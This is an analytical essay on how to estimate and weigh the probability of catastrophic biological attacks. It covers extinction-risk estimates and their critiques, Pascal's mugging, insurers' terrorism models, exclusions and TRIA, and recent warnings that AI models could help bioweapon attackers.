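Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the best-known attempt to estimate the risk of human extinction from biological weapons. Because there is no historical record of such an event, they used three rough methods.

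In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant gave a 2 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05 percent for a natural one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that these answers were probably unreliable.

Another estimate began with a risk assessment of research that makes pathogens more dangerous. That assessment put the annual chance that an accident in American research would start a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied the result by four to include research in other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would end humanity, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.

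They also extrapolated from past terrorism and war using a power law, under which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. For terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than x people is x^−0.5, so the chance that one kills more than 5 billion is about 1 in 70,000. They assumed one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction, which gives a 1.4 in a million chance of extinction each year. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

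To estimate cost-effectiveness, they imagined spending $250 billion over a century to bring health systems up to international standards, and assumed that this would cut extinction risk by 1 percent of its current level. Extinction would cost about 10^16 years of life, since 10 billion people might otherwise live on Earth at any time for another million years or more. Dividing the $250 billion by the expected life-years saved gives:

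| Method | Expected extinctions per century | Cost per life-year | Cost per life-year, discounting the future at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Power law | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest probability is more than 10,000 times their lowest. They consider anything under $100,000 per life-year a reasonable purchase. If future people count fully, the gap between the probabilities hardly affects that judgment, because even the lowest could be sixty times lower before the cost passed the limit.

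With discounting, the program is worth its cost on the survey's figures but not on those from the other methods. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say it is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 10,000 a year, but their own cost figures imply a much lower threshold, around 1 in 400,000 a year at a 5 percent discount rate. They also recommend funding more research on the risk before spending large sums, which seems right because the estimates are so far apart.

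### The criticism

The power-law estimate fits the record of smaller attacks poorly. Assuming one attack a year, it predicts that an attack will kill more than 100 people about once a decade. The chance of going fifty years without such an attack would be about 1 in 200, yet no bioterrorist attack since 1970 has killed anywhere near 100 people. The assumed rate is probably too high, because the power law describes only attacks that kill at least one person, and most recorded attacks killed nobody. Correcting the rate would lower the estimate.

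The philosopher David Thorstad thinks none of the three methods provides much credible support. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023), Thorstad notes that the assessment of pathogen research never mentions extinction, and that the worst outcome it models is 80 million deaths. Thorstad also disputes Millett and Snyder-Beattie's claim that the Aum Shinrikyo cult sought biological weapons to cause human extinction.

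Even if the probabilities were right, the stakes might be much smaller. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that preventing extinction by disease gains less if something else soon ends humanity. If the total risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, near what some people who worry about these risks believe, humanity would survive about four more centuries on average. Ten billion people living for four centuries is 4 trillion life-years, 2,500 times less than 10^16. People who think humanity is in great danger therefore have less reason to value reducing any one danger, though most of them assume the opposite.

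Thorstad also objects that the original calculation cuts the risk in every future century, though today's spending probably won't affect the distant future. If the program reduces biological risk only in this century, it gains

10^12 × 0.01 × b ÷ r life-years

where 10^12 is the number of life-years in a century, b is the biological extinction risk per century and r is the total risk. With r at 20 percent, the cost per life-year rises to between $35,000 and $100,000 on the power-law estimates, and to between about $60,000 and $3.1 million on those from pathogen research. For the survey, it is $250 to $10,000. (Thorstad's table stops at $1,000 because it gives the survey's lowest estimate as 0.005 instead of 0.0005.) By comparison, the best global health charities save a life-year for roughly $100.

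Population may also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman.

A defender can reply that the risk may not stay high. A 1 in 400 chance that humanity lasts 500 million years, as the nautilus has, would add more than a million years to humanity's expected lifespan. The arithmetic is correct, but the case for spending then depends on a small chance of an enormous future, multiplied by a small chance of preventing extinction.

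### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A very low estimate has a different problem. Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a billion. As Ord and colleagues explain, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the total probability of catastrophe is just over 1 in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

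Mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Experts also make errors when lives are at stake. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

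Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, which some people feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues concluded that its safety report shouldn't settle the question, partly because experts had missed a flaw in the safety case for an older collider at Brookhaven, New York. One analysis put the chance that the Brookhaven collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter" at below 2 in a billion a year. The analysis took around 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the overall chance of error about 0.3 percent. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found the flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, but any living observer would see a planet that had survived, however dangerous the universe was. The corrected estimate was no higher, at below 1 in a trillion. *Judicial Review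 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) raises the same concern about a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10^−40, because nobody can be that sure of an argument.

A mistake in an estimate of 10 percent could just as easily hide a lower risk as a higher one, but an estimate of 1 in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. Ord and colleagues reject the worry that the argument would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they reply that keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. This is essentially Hansson's test of alternative effects.

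The weak point is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues only supposed that it was 1 in 1,000. If it were 1 in a billion, doubt about the safety argument would add almost nothing to the estimated risk. They admit that people have very little idea what this number should be for colliders. Their reasoning therefore shows that a very low estimate needs independent support, but it doesn't show what the true risk is.

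Few probability estimates for biological attacks are low enough for a flaw in the underlying argument to matter much. Such a flaw is a serious problem for someone who puts the chance of an attack with 100,000 deaths at 1 in a billion, but an estimate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high or too low.

### Fat tails

Under the power law for terrorism, attacks that kill between 1 million and 10 million people add about three times as many expected deaths as attacks that kill between 100,000 and 1 million. The larger attacks are about a third as likely but kill ten times as many people. Each tenfold increase in size adds more expected deaths than the last, so the total would be infinite if the world's population were unlimited.

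In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a related result about climate change, the "dismal theorem". Scientists have limited data on warming, so they are unsure both which outcome is most likely and how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Allowing for that uncertainty makes the tail fatter. If people's welfare also falls without limit as their consumption approaches zero, the expected loss is infinite, and society should pay almost any amount to make the future slightly safer.

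Weitzman's point was that a cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe may depend mostly on how the analyst treats extreme outcomes, including where they cap the loss. He didn't recommend unlimited spending to prevent one. Another economist, William Nordhaus, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, one of which is that the possible loss is unlimited. An attack can't kill more people than are alive, so the expected number of deaths is always finite. But that number can still depend mainly on attacks far larger than any on record.

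### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which expected-value reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. In the version by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks for Pascal's wallet and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the expected gain is 100 happy days. He values those days more than his wallet, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more doubtful, the mugger could have promised more.

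Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a chance of a large enough gain to a certain good, however small the chance. Acting on a small probability isn't in itself fanatical. As the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes, people vote even though one vote almost never decides an election.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the objection for AI by pointing out that the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Most estimates of the probability of biological attack are also far from tiny. For example, in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti considers a scenario in which AI raises the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 percent.

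Some arguments about extinction are closer to the mugger's. Suppose someone asks for $1,000 because it might cut the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion. If 100 trillion people will live in the future, the donation would save 100 lives in expectation, at $10 each. Balfour makes the resemblance explicit in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a stranger in a pub uses plausible facts about humanity's long-term future to argue for a free pint.

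Avoiding fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9 percent chance of giving ten years, then keeps offering swaps, each for ten times as many years at a slightly lower chance. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of an unimaginably long life and will almost certainly die at once.

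Beckstead and Thomas call someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first "reckless". They call someone who refuses one of the trades "timid", because that person passes up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other choice is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first, which breaks the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

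### What each way out costs

One response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Under Buffon's cutoff, the invented city would ignore any release even slightly less likely than its original estimate. Monton's cutoff is low enough that none of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates would be treated as zero.

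The effect of any cutoff also depends on how people divide up a risk. A danger with a 1 in 10 million chance of happening each day has about a 1 in 27,000 chance each year. A planner who ignores risks below 1 in a million would therefore ignore the daily risk but not the yearly one.

Another response, known as bounded utility, is to put a ceiling on how much any outcome can count. If no loss can count for more than 10 billion deaths, the city's program can't break even at probabilities below 1 in 2.5 billion, however large the disaster, so a low enough probability estimate can again count against it. But once a loss reaches the ceiling, additional deaths no longer count. A limit that is approached gradually has a milder form of the same problem, because each additional death counts for less as the total rises.

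People can also accept fanaticism, which is consistent but would require them to let 100,000 people die for a minuscule chance of saving a sufficiently vast number. Some defenders reply that refusing the mugger might bring an equally vast reward from someone else, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel almost exactly, because when the stakes are that large, even a slight reason to think one more likely than the other would determine the choice.

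The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would rather keep decision theory for ordinary cases. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that it breaks down when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational. This view is appealing, but a planner still wouldn't know how large the stakes must be before the theory breaks down.

A planner can avoid much of this trouble by first checking whether a measure is worth its cost without counting future generations. If extinction took 40 years from each of the 8 billion people alive today, 320 billion life-years would be lost. At $100,000 per life-year, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion program would break even if the chance of extinction from disease was about 1 in 1,300 per century. The survey's estimate of 2 percent is well above that threshold and would still be above it if it were ten times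 smaller, but not if it were a hundred times smaller. The power-law estimates are below the threshold.

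## How insurers and catastrophe models treat biological terrorism

Insurers need a probability more than most planners do, because they have to set a premium for each policy and can go bankrupt after one attack if they set it far too low. Few if any American property insurers measured their exposure to terrorism before September 11, according to comments the American Academy of Actuaries (2006) submitted to a presidential working group. The attacks cost insurers more than $40 billion, and firms that modeled hurricanes and earthquakes soon began to model terrorism too. The two best-known models, from Risk Management Solutions (RMS, now owned by Moody's) and AIR Worldwide (now operating under the name of its parent company, Verisk), both cover biological attacks.

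### How a terrorism model works

Modelers start with a long list of hypothetical attacks, each with a weapon and a target. They place each attack on a map of insured buildings and people and calculate what insurers would have to pay. For anthrax, RMS varies the amount released, the wind, and whether the attack is indoors or outdoors. Modelers then estimate how likely each attack is compared with the others, and how often attacks of any kind succeed. The government's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment combined probabilities and consequences similarly.

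RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a paper from about 2013, describes a list of more than 90,000 attacks, about 47,000 of which use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons against American targets. A scenario on the list can have a minute probability, so these counts don't mean that RMS expected half of all attacks to be CBRN attacks. AIR Worldwide's *AIR Terrorism Model* lists over a million attacks across 500,000 simulated years. Its biological weapons are anthrax and smallpox, each in three sizes.

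Catastrophe models estimate the likelihood of attacks mostly from expert opinion, though their loss estimates draw partly on decades of military research into the effects of weapons. AIR Worldwide (2016) used a panel of counterterrorism specialists with experience at agencies such as the FBI and CIA, and combined their answers by the Delphi method. In Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003), a spokesman, Seaquist, said that the distribution of attacks mattered more than their number.

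RMS relied more on records. It counted plots that had led to convictions, added the few that the authorities had failed to stop, and assumed that plots with more members are more likely to leak. It concluded that the frequency of attacks on the United States was "quite narrowly bounded". That is believable for bombs, since there had been about 30 major plots in the decade after September 11, but convictions for bomb plots are little evidence of how many people could make a kilogram of anthrax. The Academy points out that modelers have thousands of tornadoes and hundreds of hurricanes to study, but only one catastrophic terrorist attack in the United States.

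RMS also assumes that terrorists try to cause as much loss as security allows. It calls this conservative, because less competent terrorists would do less damage. The assumption adds some worst-case reasoning to an otherwise probabilistic model.

### Average annual loss and the exceedance curve

Suppose a very small model contains three attacks, with invented numbers. Experts think some attack succeeds about once in ten years, so the overall frequency is 10 percent a year. They also divide that 10 percent among the three:

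| Attack | Share of attacks | Annual chance | Insured loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck bomb | 90% | 9% | $5 billion | $450 million |
| Small anthrax release | 9% | 0.9% | $40 billion | $360 million |
| Large anthrax release | 1% | 0.1% | $200 billion | $200 million |

The average annual loss, or expected loss for one year, is $1.01 billion, the sum of the last column. Anthrax accounts for a tenth of the attacks but more than half of this loss.

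An insurer also wants to know how bad a bad year could be. An exceedance-probability curve gives, for each size of loss, the chance that the year's losses will be at least that large. (The National Academies use an anthrax attack to illustrate one.) If there is never more than one attack a year, the curve for the small model has three steps:

| Loss of at least | Annual chance | Return period |
|---|---|---|
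| $5 billion | 9% + 0.9% + 0.1% = 10% | 10 years |
| $40 billion | 0.9% + 0.1% = 1% | 100 years |
| $200 billion | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

A loss's return period is 1 divided by its annual chance. A "100-year loss" has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and about a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a century.

The average annual loss and the 100-year loss both depend on the probability of attack. If attacks became ten times rarer, the average annual loss would fall to $101 million and the 100-year loss would fall from $40 billion to $5 billion. But a company that watches only one point on the loss curve can miss a large change in risk. If the experts tripled their estimate of the probability of the large release and slightly lowered their estimate for the truck bomb, the average annual loss would rise to $1.4 billion, but the 250-year loss, a common industry measure, would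 still be $40 billion.

The averages are also very uncertain. In RMS's model the measure of uncertainty was almost six times the average annual loss itself.

### Published losses that assume an attack

Newspapers and lobbyists usually quote the loss column, which contains no probabilities, rather than the curve. Verisk's documentation distinguishes between a "deterministic" model, which estimates the loss from a chosen attack, and a "stochastic" model, which covers many possible attacks. Verisk offers only deterministic models for countries outside the United States.

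The Academy published the best-known set of deterministic figures in 2006, with help from AIR. Each number is the insured loss in billions of dollars if the attack happens:

| Attack | New York | Washington | San Francisco | Des Moines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large CBRN | 778.1 | 196.8 | 171.2 | 42.3 |
| Medium CBRN | 446.5 | 106.2 | 92.2 | 27.3 |
| Truck bomb | 11.8 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 3.0 |

The Academy didn't say which CBRN weapon it had in mind, so we can't treat the $778 billion as the cost of a biological attack. It also didn't say how likely the attack was, but it described such events as "hundreds of times more severe than the modeled average annual loss". If the New York loss is at least 200 times the average, the attack's annual probability in the model can't be above 1 in 200, because the attack alone would then account for more than the entire average. The probability the modelers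 used may have been far lower.

RMS's paper specifies the weapon, an anthrax slurry released in Philadelphia. RMS estimated that 75 kilograms would kill 60,000 people and cause $216 billion in losses, and that one kilogram would kill 10,000 and cause $44 billion. Danzig's planning figure for a single gram, multiplied by a thousand, would mean at least 100,000 people exposed to a lethal dose. Some of the difference is probably real, since a bigger cloud partly covers people who are already exposed, and antibiotics would save some of them. The difference still suggests that RMS's loss estimates are less certain than their precise dollar amounts imply.

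The loss also depends on how the authorities respond. In 2003 RMS estimated the cost of a biological attack that DHS had simulated in an exercise, again assuming that the attack occurs. According to Claims Journal's *RMS Provides Cost Estimates for Bioterrorism Attack Simulation* (2003), delivering antibiotics quickly to the general population would have kept the cost to between $1.7 billion and $5.5 billion, far less than under the other response RMS considered.

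### Why insurers leave biological attacks out

Most property and casualty policies exclude CBRN losses or pay only a small fixed amount for them, according to *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025), a joint report by the Geneva Association, whose members are insurance companies, and IFTRIP, a forum of national terrorism pools.

One reason is that the claims would arrive together. An insurer might cover 10,000 workers for $500,000 each, when each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in a year. If they die independently, about 10 die in an average year, which costs $5 million. The chance of more than 25 deaths is below 1 in 50,000, so $12.5 million would cover the claims in almost any year. The risk is different if all 10,000 work in one district and the only danger is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a release that kills everyone there. The average annual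 loss is still $5 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion in a year with a release.

Ambiguous probabilities make this worse. If experts put the annual chance of a $1 billion claim between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the premium needed to cover the average loss ranges from $1 million to $10 million. An insurer may be charging too little if it sets its premium near the bottom of that range, but may find no buyers near the top. GAO concluded in 2006 that CBRN risks "largely diverge from commonly accepted principles used in determining insurability" (ThinkAdvisor's *GAO Examines Insurability of NBCR Terrorism* (2006)). It also thought the market was highly unlikely to expand such cover by itself, as GlobeSt's *GAO Terrorism Insurance Soloing Not Doable* (2006) reported.

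Investors were also reluctant to take on terrorism risk. Insurers sometimes pass on hurricane risk by selling catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. The Academy knew of no bond that covered terrorism alone, and said that rating agencies were unwilling to rely on the terrorism models.

The Academy's worst scenario would also threaten insurers' solvency. Of the $778 billion in losses, $696 billion would fall on property and casualty insurers, whose combined surplus (the money they hold beyond what they expect to owe) was $414 billion. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, might have offered about $9 billion of terrorism cover by 2007, and much of that excluded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks.

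The solvency argument fails the probability test, but an insurer still has good reason to consider the worst outcome by itself, because it has promised to pay claims and has limited capital. A claim too large for it to pay would still be too large if the attack were a tenth as likely, and its collapse would also hurt customers with ordinary home and car policies. A government deciding how much to spend on vaccines is in a different position because it can borrow and tax.

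Some insurers can't use exclusions. State laws generally require workers' compensation to cover injuries and deaths on the job whatever the cause, and regulators haven't allowed terrorism exclusions in group life insurance. These two kinds of policy make up 73 percent of the $778 billion. Companies can reduce that exposure only by selling fewer policies. In a 2005 survey, about a third of group life insurers said they had restricted cover for some groups because of where they worked.

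Property insurers have more freedom, but in 2008 GAO found them relying on old nuclear and pollution exclusions that courts might not apply to terrorism, because the exclusions weren't written with terrorism in mind (PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Still Won't Cover NBCR Attacks* (2008)). Verisk's *AIR Terrorism Model* lets insurers calculate their losses with separate exclusions for pollution and for bacteria and viruses.

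### The federal backstop and Pool Re

After September 11, reinsurers almost completely stopped selling terrorism cover. Without it, developers struggled to borrow, and the rating agency Fitch downgraded more than $4 billion of commercial mortgage securities. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). TRIA requires commercial property and casualty insurers to offer terrorism cover, though customers need not buy it. The government pays part of the losses from any attack that the Treasury secretary certifies.

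Under the 2013 terms, an insurer first paid a deductible equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums, and the federal government then paid 85 percent of the remaining claims. An insurer with $2 billion in premiums and $10 billion in claims would have paid a $400 million deductible plus 15 percent of the remaining $9.6 billion, for a total of $1.84 billion. Congress has since cut the federal share to 80 percent.

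TRIA provides limited coverage for biological attacks. According to GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2006), TRIA covers a certified attack with any weapon, but only if the underlying policy covers that type of loss. A property policy that excludes all contamination therefore excludes contamination caused by terrorists. *The hidden coverage gaps behind America's terrorism backstop* (Snape, 2026) warns that policy exclusions can still leave customers exposed. TRIA also limits the combined payments of insurers and government to $100 billion a year, about a seventh of the $696 billion in the Academy's worst scenario.

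No attack has ever triggered the federal terrorism insurance program. It expires on December 31, 2027 unless Congress renews it, and both chambers have voted to extend it to 2034. The House passed its bill 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026 (Real Estate Roundtable, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026), and the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The bills set different thresholds, so the two chambers had to agree on one text before the extension could become law (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). The House version would raise the minimum loss for an attack to be certified from $5 million to $10 million.

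In Britain, by contrast, the government and insurers set up Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombings in the City of London led reinsurers to withdraw. British insurers own the pool and pay premiums into it, and if an attack exhausts its funds, the Treasury lends it the rest. Since 2003, Pool Re has covered biological contamination of commercial property, which most American property policies exclude. It insures buildings and lost business, so it wouldn't compensate families for deaths. In 2019 it sold a catastrophe bond for terrorism alone, a type of bond the Academy had looked for and not found. British insurers can offer this cover because the state backs the pool, not necessarily because they think an attack is less likely in London than in New York.

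### AI exclusions and AI catastrophes

Insurers have recently begun to exclude losses from AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude liabilities connected with AI tools such as chatbots. In January 2026 Verisk, which also writes standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. Most of the harms in question were ordinary, such as defamation by a chatbot. But thousands of companies may use the same model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, much as one biological release could in the district with 10,000 workers.

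These exclusions have little to do with biological weapons. If an AI model helped someone carry out an anthrax attack, the families of workers who died would have the same workers' compensation claims as after any other attack, though the attack might also lead to a lawsuit against the model's developer.

Cristian Trout proposed in 2024 that developers of the most capable AI models should have to insure themselves against catastrophes, as nuclear plant operators do. American operators buy a fixed amount of private insurance and share larger losses among themselves, up to a limit set by Congress. Trout expects insurers with money at stake to monitor developers and press for better safety. This arrangement could work well for an accident inside a developer's own systems, but it is harder to apply to a biological attack because investigators would have to establish which model the attacker had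 used and whether a textbook would have been just as useful.

Some losses would be too large for any insurance. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been an uninsurable one. Suppose an incident does $10 million of damage and had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion. The expected loss from the catastrophe was $100 million, which a court could add to the damages. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could put it out of business. If the probability were a tenth as high, the extra damages would be $10 million, so the proposal passes the probability test. But it requires judges and juries to estimate a probability that insurers say they can't estimate.

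### What a price, a cap and an exclusion reveal

A premium reflects the insurer's estimate of the probability of an attack, but that estimate can be hard to infer from the price. The insurer discussed earlier, which covers 10,000 workers in one district, needs about $5 billion in reserve to be sure of paying. If investors want an 8 percent return on that money, the capital costs $400 million a year. The premium is then roughly $405 million, of which only $5 million is the expected loss. Dividing the premium by the $5 billion payout would suggest an annual attack probability of about 8 percent, but the insurer's estimate is 0.1 percent.

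Government support pushes the price down. RMS noted that terrorism premiums had fallen steadily for ten years. The risk may have fallen, but insurers were also competing for customers while backed by federal protection that they paid nothing for in advance. Evan Greenberg, the head of the insurer ACE, said that he wouldn't offer terrorism cover without TRIA, and that his company's earnings from it were "a rounding error".

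An insurer's cap on its exposure mostly reflects how much it can afford to lose. Insurers commonly draw a circle around a likely target and add up the benefits owed to everyone inside it, assuming that all of them would die and nobody outside would be hurt. Likelihood matters mainly in the choice of target. If 2,000 insured people work inside the circle and each has a $500,000 policy, the exposure is $1 billion, and a company that can afford to lose only $600 million must turn some customers away.

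An exclusion is even weaker evidence of how likely an attack is. An insurer that would go bankrupt after a biological attack has reason to exclude it whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, so the exclusion should barely change anyone's estimate. The absence of exclusions before 2001 wasn't reassuring either, since many insurers covered such attacks because they hadn't thought about them.

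The timing of exclusions also suggests that they depend on the law and not only on the threat. When TRIA briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically across the country (Office of Senator Crapo's *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*), although terrorists were no more dangerous than the week before. In France and Spain, the law makes the cover mandatory for property, and insurers provide it.

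The Geneva Association and IFTRIP's report attributes the industry's exclusions to the size and uncertainty of the losses. It also repeats the British government's 2021 forecast that a successful CBRN terrorist attack was likely by 2030, but not as the reason for the exclusions. The forecast sets no minimum size for an attack. The report counts two successful biological attacks in 2020 that hurt nobody, and another like them might be enough to make the forecast come true without costing insurers anything.

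The best evidence of how likely insurers think a biological attack is comes from the attack frequency in the models they use. That number is based largely on the judgments of panels of former officials and other specialists, so citing both an expert survey and an insurer's model in support of the same warning may count the same opinions twice.

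## AI-bio warnings that give no probability

Many of the people who warned in 2025 and 2026 that AI could help someone carry out a biological attack gave no probability, but they may still have considered likelihood. For example, a doctor may advise removing a mole because it has changed shape, without giving a probability of cancer. That advice still depends on likelihood, because it would be different if the mole looked the same as ever. A doctor who wanted to remove every mole because any of them could be cancer would be arguing from possibility alone.

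### "Sooner or later"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave one of the most prominent of these warnings in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on January 26. He sees "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties "potentially in the millions or more", over "a few years" in which millions of people could use capable models, but he gives no probability.

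Amodei argues that mass killing takes both ability and motive, which rarely occur in the same person. Someone who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks the skill. Amodei fears that an AI model could guide the loner through the work over weeks or months, the way technical support helps someone fix a computer. He writes that if many such people get an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it".

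Amodei's is a "not if but when" claim with a known speaker. It is more careful than most of the older ones because it applies only if killing has become easy, and he also says he would bet against an attack the instant it becomes widely possible. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) is more cautious still. It warns of a higher risk that a lethal human-made pathogen will emerge "one day" and adds that experts hotly debate how large the risk is. The headline of an October article by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid* (2026), is blunter than Amodei's claim, but an editor may have written it.

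If an attack will come "sooner or later," how soon depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to kill millions and have an AI model that will help them. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any year, the chance of at least one attack is about 10 percent a year. If each has a 1 in a million chance, it is about 0.1 percent a year, and it would take almost 700 years for the chance of at least one attack to reach 50 percent. Amodei's remark that the motive "only has to materialize once" is equally true in both cases.

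Amodei calls lack of motive the best objection to his view. A biological attack might infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and requires months of patient laboratory work. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, makes a similar point in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying that most people don't want to commit terrorism because "they're busy". Amodei answers that lack of motive is flimsy protection, since motives can change and organized terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, can be very patient. He is right that nobody should rely on it alone. But if it makes an attack a hundred times less likely, that should affect how much society spends on preventing one.

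On ability, Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. This ratio means little without a starting probability, since tripling a 1 in 1,000 chance adds far more danger than tripling a 1 in a million chance. The measurements may also be narrower than his phrase suggests. In a trial described in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet, but all of them made critical errors. A higher score on a written plan doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of carrying it out.

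Amodei wants AI companies to block dangerous answers with classifiers, programs that monitor what a model produces. He also supports mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genes, transparency laws, and research on air purification and faster vaccines. If an attack were ten times less likely, that probably wouldn't change the case for classifiers, which add close to 5 percent to the running costs of some Anthropic models. But it could delay stricter laws, which he wants only once there are "clearer thresholds of risk", though he thinks that time may be near for biological weapons.

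One passage of the essay depends less on likelihood. After discussing mirror life, Amodei writes that such risks are obscure and "might seem unlikely", but that their consequences are so large that people should treat them as a "first-class risk". Here he ranks a threat by its scale, as the CDC did with smallpox, so a tenfold drop in probability would not change its rank.

### Tacit knowledge

Amodei's loner is dangerous only if a model can teach laboratory skill through words. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that it can in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published in December by the research organization RAND. They claim that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon. In their view, safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into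 words, as a barrier. They think this leads to "an increased probability that such weapons will be used", but don't give the starting probability or the size of the increase.

Brent and McKelvey's historical evidence is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who set off a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of their paper, Breivik had no real scientific training but learned the chemistry from the internet and solved problems as they came up. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work that biologists do with animal viruses. They also questioned three AI models about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that much supposedly tacit knowledge can be broken into parts that a model can explain.

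Breivik's case is good evidence that an untrained person can sometimes do difficult technical work. It gives little indication of how often this happens, because he is studied because he succeeded, and nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and gave up. Aum Shinrikyo had more people and still failed to obtain a disease-causing strain. The conversations about poliovirus tested only whether the instructions were right. The trial with 153 novices is more relevant to whether a novice could follow them, although it used models that are now out of date.

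In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge is more than unwritten laboratory tips. Some of it, she writes, consists of habits that scientists don't know they have, and some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up. Staff at a Soviet plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, received detailed protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon that another institute had designed, but they still took five years to produce it. They couldn't close the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them. She adds that a novice can't tell when an AI model's instructions are wrong.

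Her example shows that making a weapon takes much more than a recipe. It is less relevant to a pandemic, because the Soviet Union wanted anthrax in industrial quantities, whereas a contagious disease can spread from a small outbreak. Her article gives good reasons to think that an attack is less likely than the warnings imply, but it also gives no probability, so readers can't tell how much less likely.

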